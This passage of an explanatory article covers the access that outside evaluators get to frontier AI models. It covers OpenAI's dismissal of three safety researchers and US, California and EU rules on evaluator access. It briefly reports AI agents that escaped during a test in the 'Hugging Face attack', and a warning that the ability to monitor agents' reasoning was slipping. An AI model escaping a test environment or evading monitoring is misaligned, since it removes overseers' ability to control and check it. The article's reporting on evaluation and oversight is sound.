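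Transluce accepted a stricter limit and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on such a model. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed a serious fault in an internal model, it could tell OpenAI but not the public.

### Three dismissals

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni said he had also worked on the investigation.

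The researchers say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outsiders. In posts that appear in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR. He said that OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

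Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denied sharing any, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement to the Wall Street Journal, reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, it said an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. It also said it remained committed to third-party evaluators and agreed with the recommendations in a letter the three had sent to its safety leadership.

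Neither side has published enough to settle the matter. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee may break a confidentiality rule while doing what an outside investigator needs. During the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI's researchers explained how the company had assembled the datasets, and the team found this very helpful.

Three OpenAI employees have just lost their jobs in a dispute over contact with outsiders. Whoever is right, a colleague who notices a gap in what Apollo has received has a good reason to say nothing. If that colleague isn't on the approved list, OpenAI will learn of any approach to Apollo. Apollo may therefore never hear about the gap.

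### What the law requires

Evaluators would be in a stronger position if companies had to give them access. In the United States, the nearest thing to a national rule is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from six companies signed on 29 September. The companies pledged to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The one-page accord is voluntary, and Reuters reports that it does not specify how the reviews should work. It gives nobody a right to training data and offers nothing to researchers the companies have not chosen.

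California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face attack did not qualify. The law defines such incidents narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from what a model does outside an evaluation, and these agents escaped during a test.

Other proposals in California concern the auditors. As drafted in 2025, SB 813 would have had the state approve private bodies to verify AI companies' safety work, and AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Rules like these could make it harder for a company to pick a friendly evaluator. But registration would not entitle an auditor to any access, and neither proposal centred on access to training data.

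The European Union goes further with a voluntary Code of Practice from 2025, which contains detailed terms for the most capable models. The EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluation but does not require it, NPR reports. A company that signs the Code agrees to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for evaluators and found none. Evaluation teams should get what each test needs, which can include activations, gradients, a version of the model with minimal safeguards, and relevant training data. The Code treats 20 business days as enough for most tests.

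Actual access can fall far short of that figure. NPR reports that SecureBio, which tested Astra for biological risks, agreed with OpenAI on five business days but received four, and had to narrow its assessment. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluation group, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release.

The Code also lets researchers whom no company has approached apply for access. Signatories agree to give some outside evaluators free access after a model's release and to publish their criteria for judging applications. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who publish findings and follow the rules on disclosure, much like the safe harbor that researchers in the United States have asked for. The company still decides who meets its criteria, and the access covers versions of the model and its chain of thought but not the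 training data.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine companies that refuse. It can ask for access through an API or by other technical means, including source code. The AI Act does not list searching the training data among these powers, but the Commission can request any further information it needs to check that a company is complying. A researcher appointed by the Commission could therefore get access without being chosen by the company. Anyone else would have to wait for whatever the Commission published.

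Goyal and colleagues describe the choice as a spectrum, from a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access to many outside auditors with less access but more independence. Their experiments showed that an auditor without internal access can sometimes compensate with more queries, but that would not help someone who needs to know what data a model was trained on.

A court could order a company to disclose records that it has not offered to any evaluator. In November, California sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers may obtain such records from OpenAI, but they would probably have to keep most of them confidential, as in the newspapers' copyright case.
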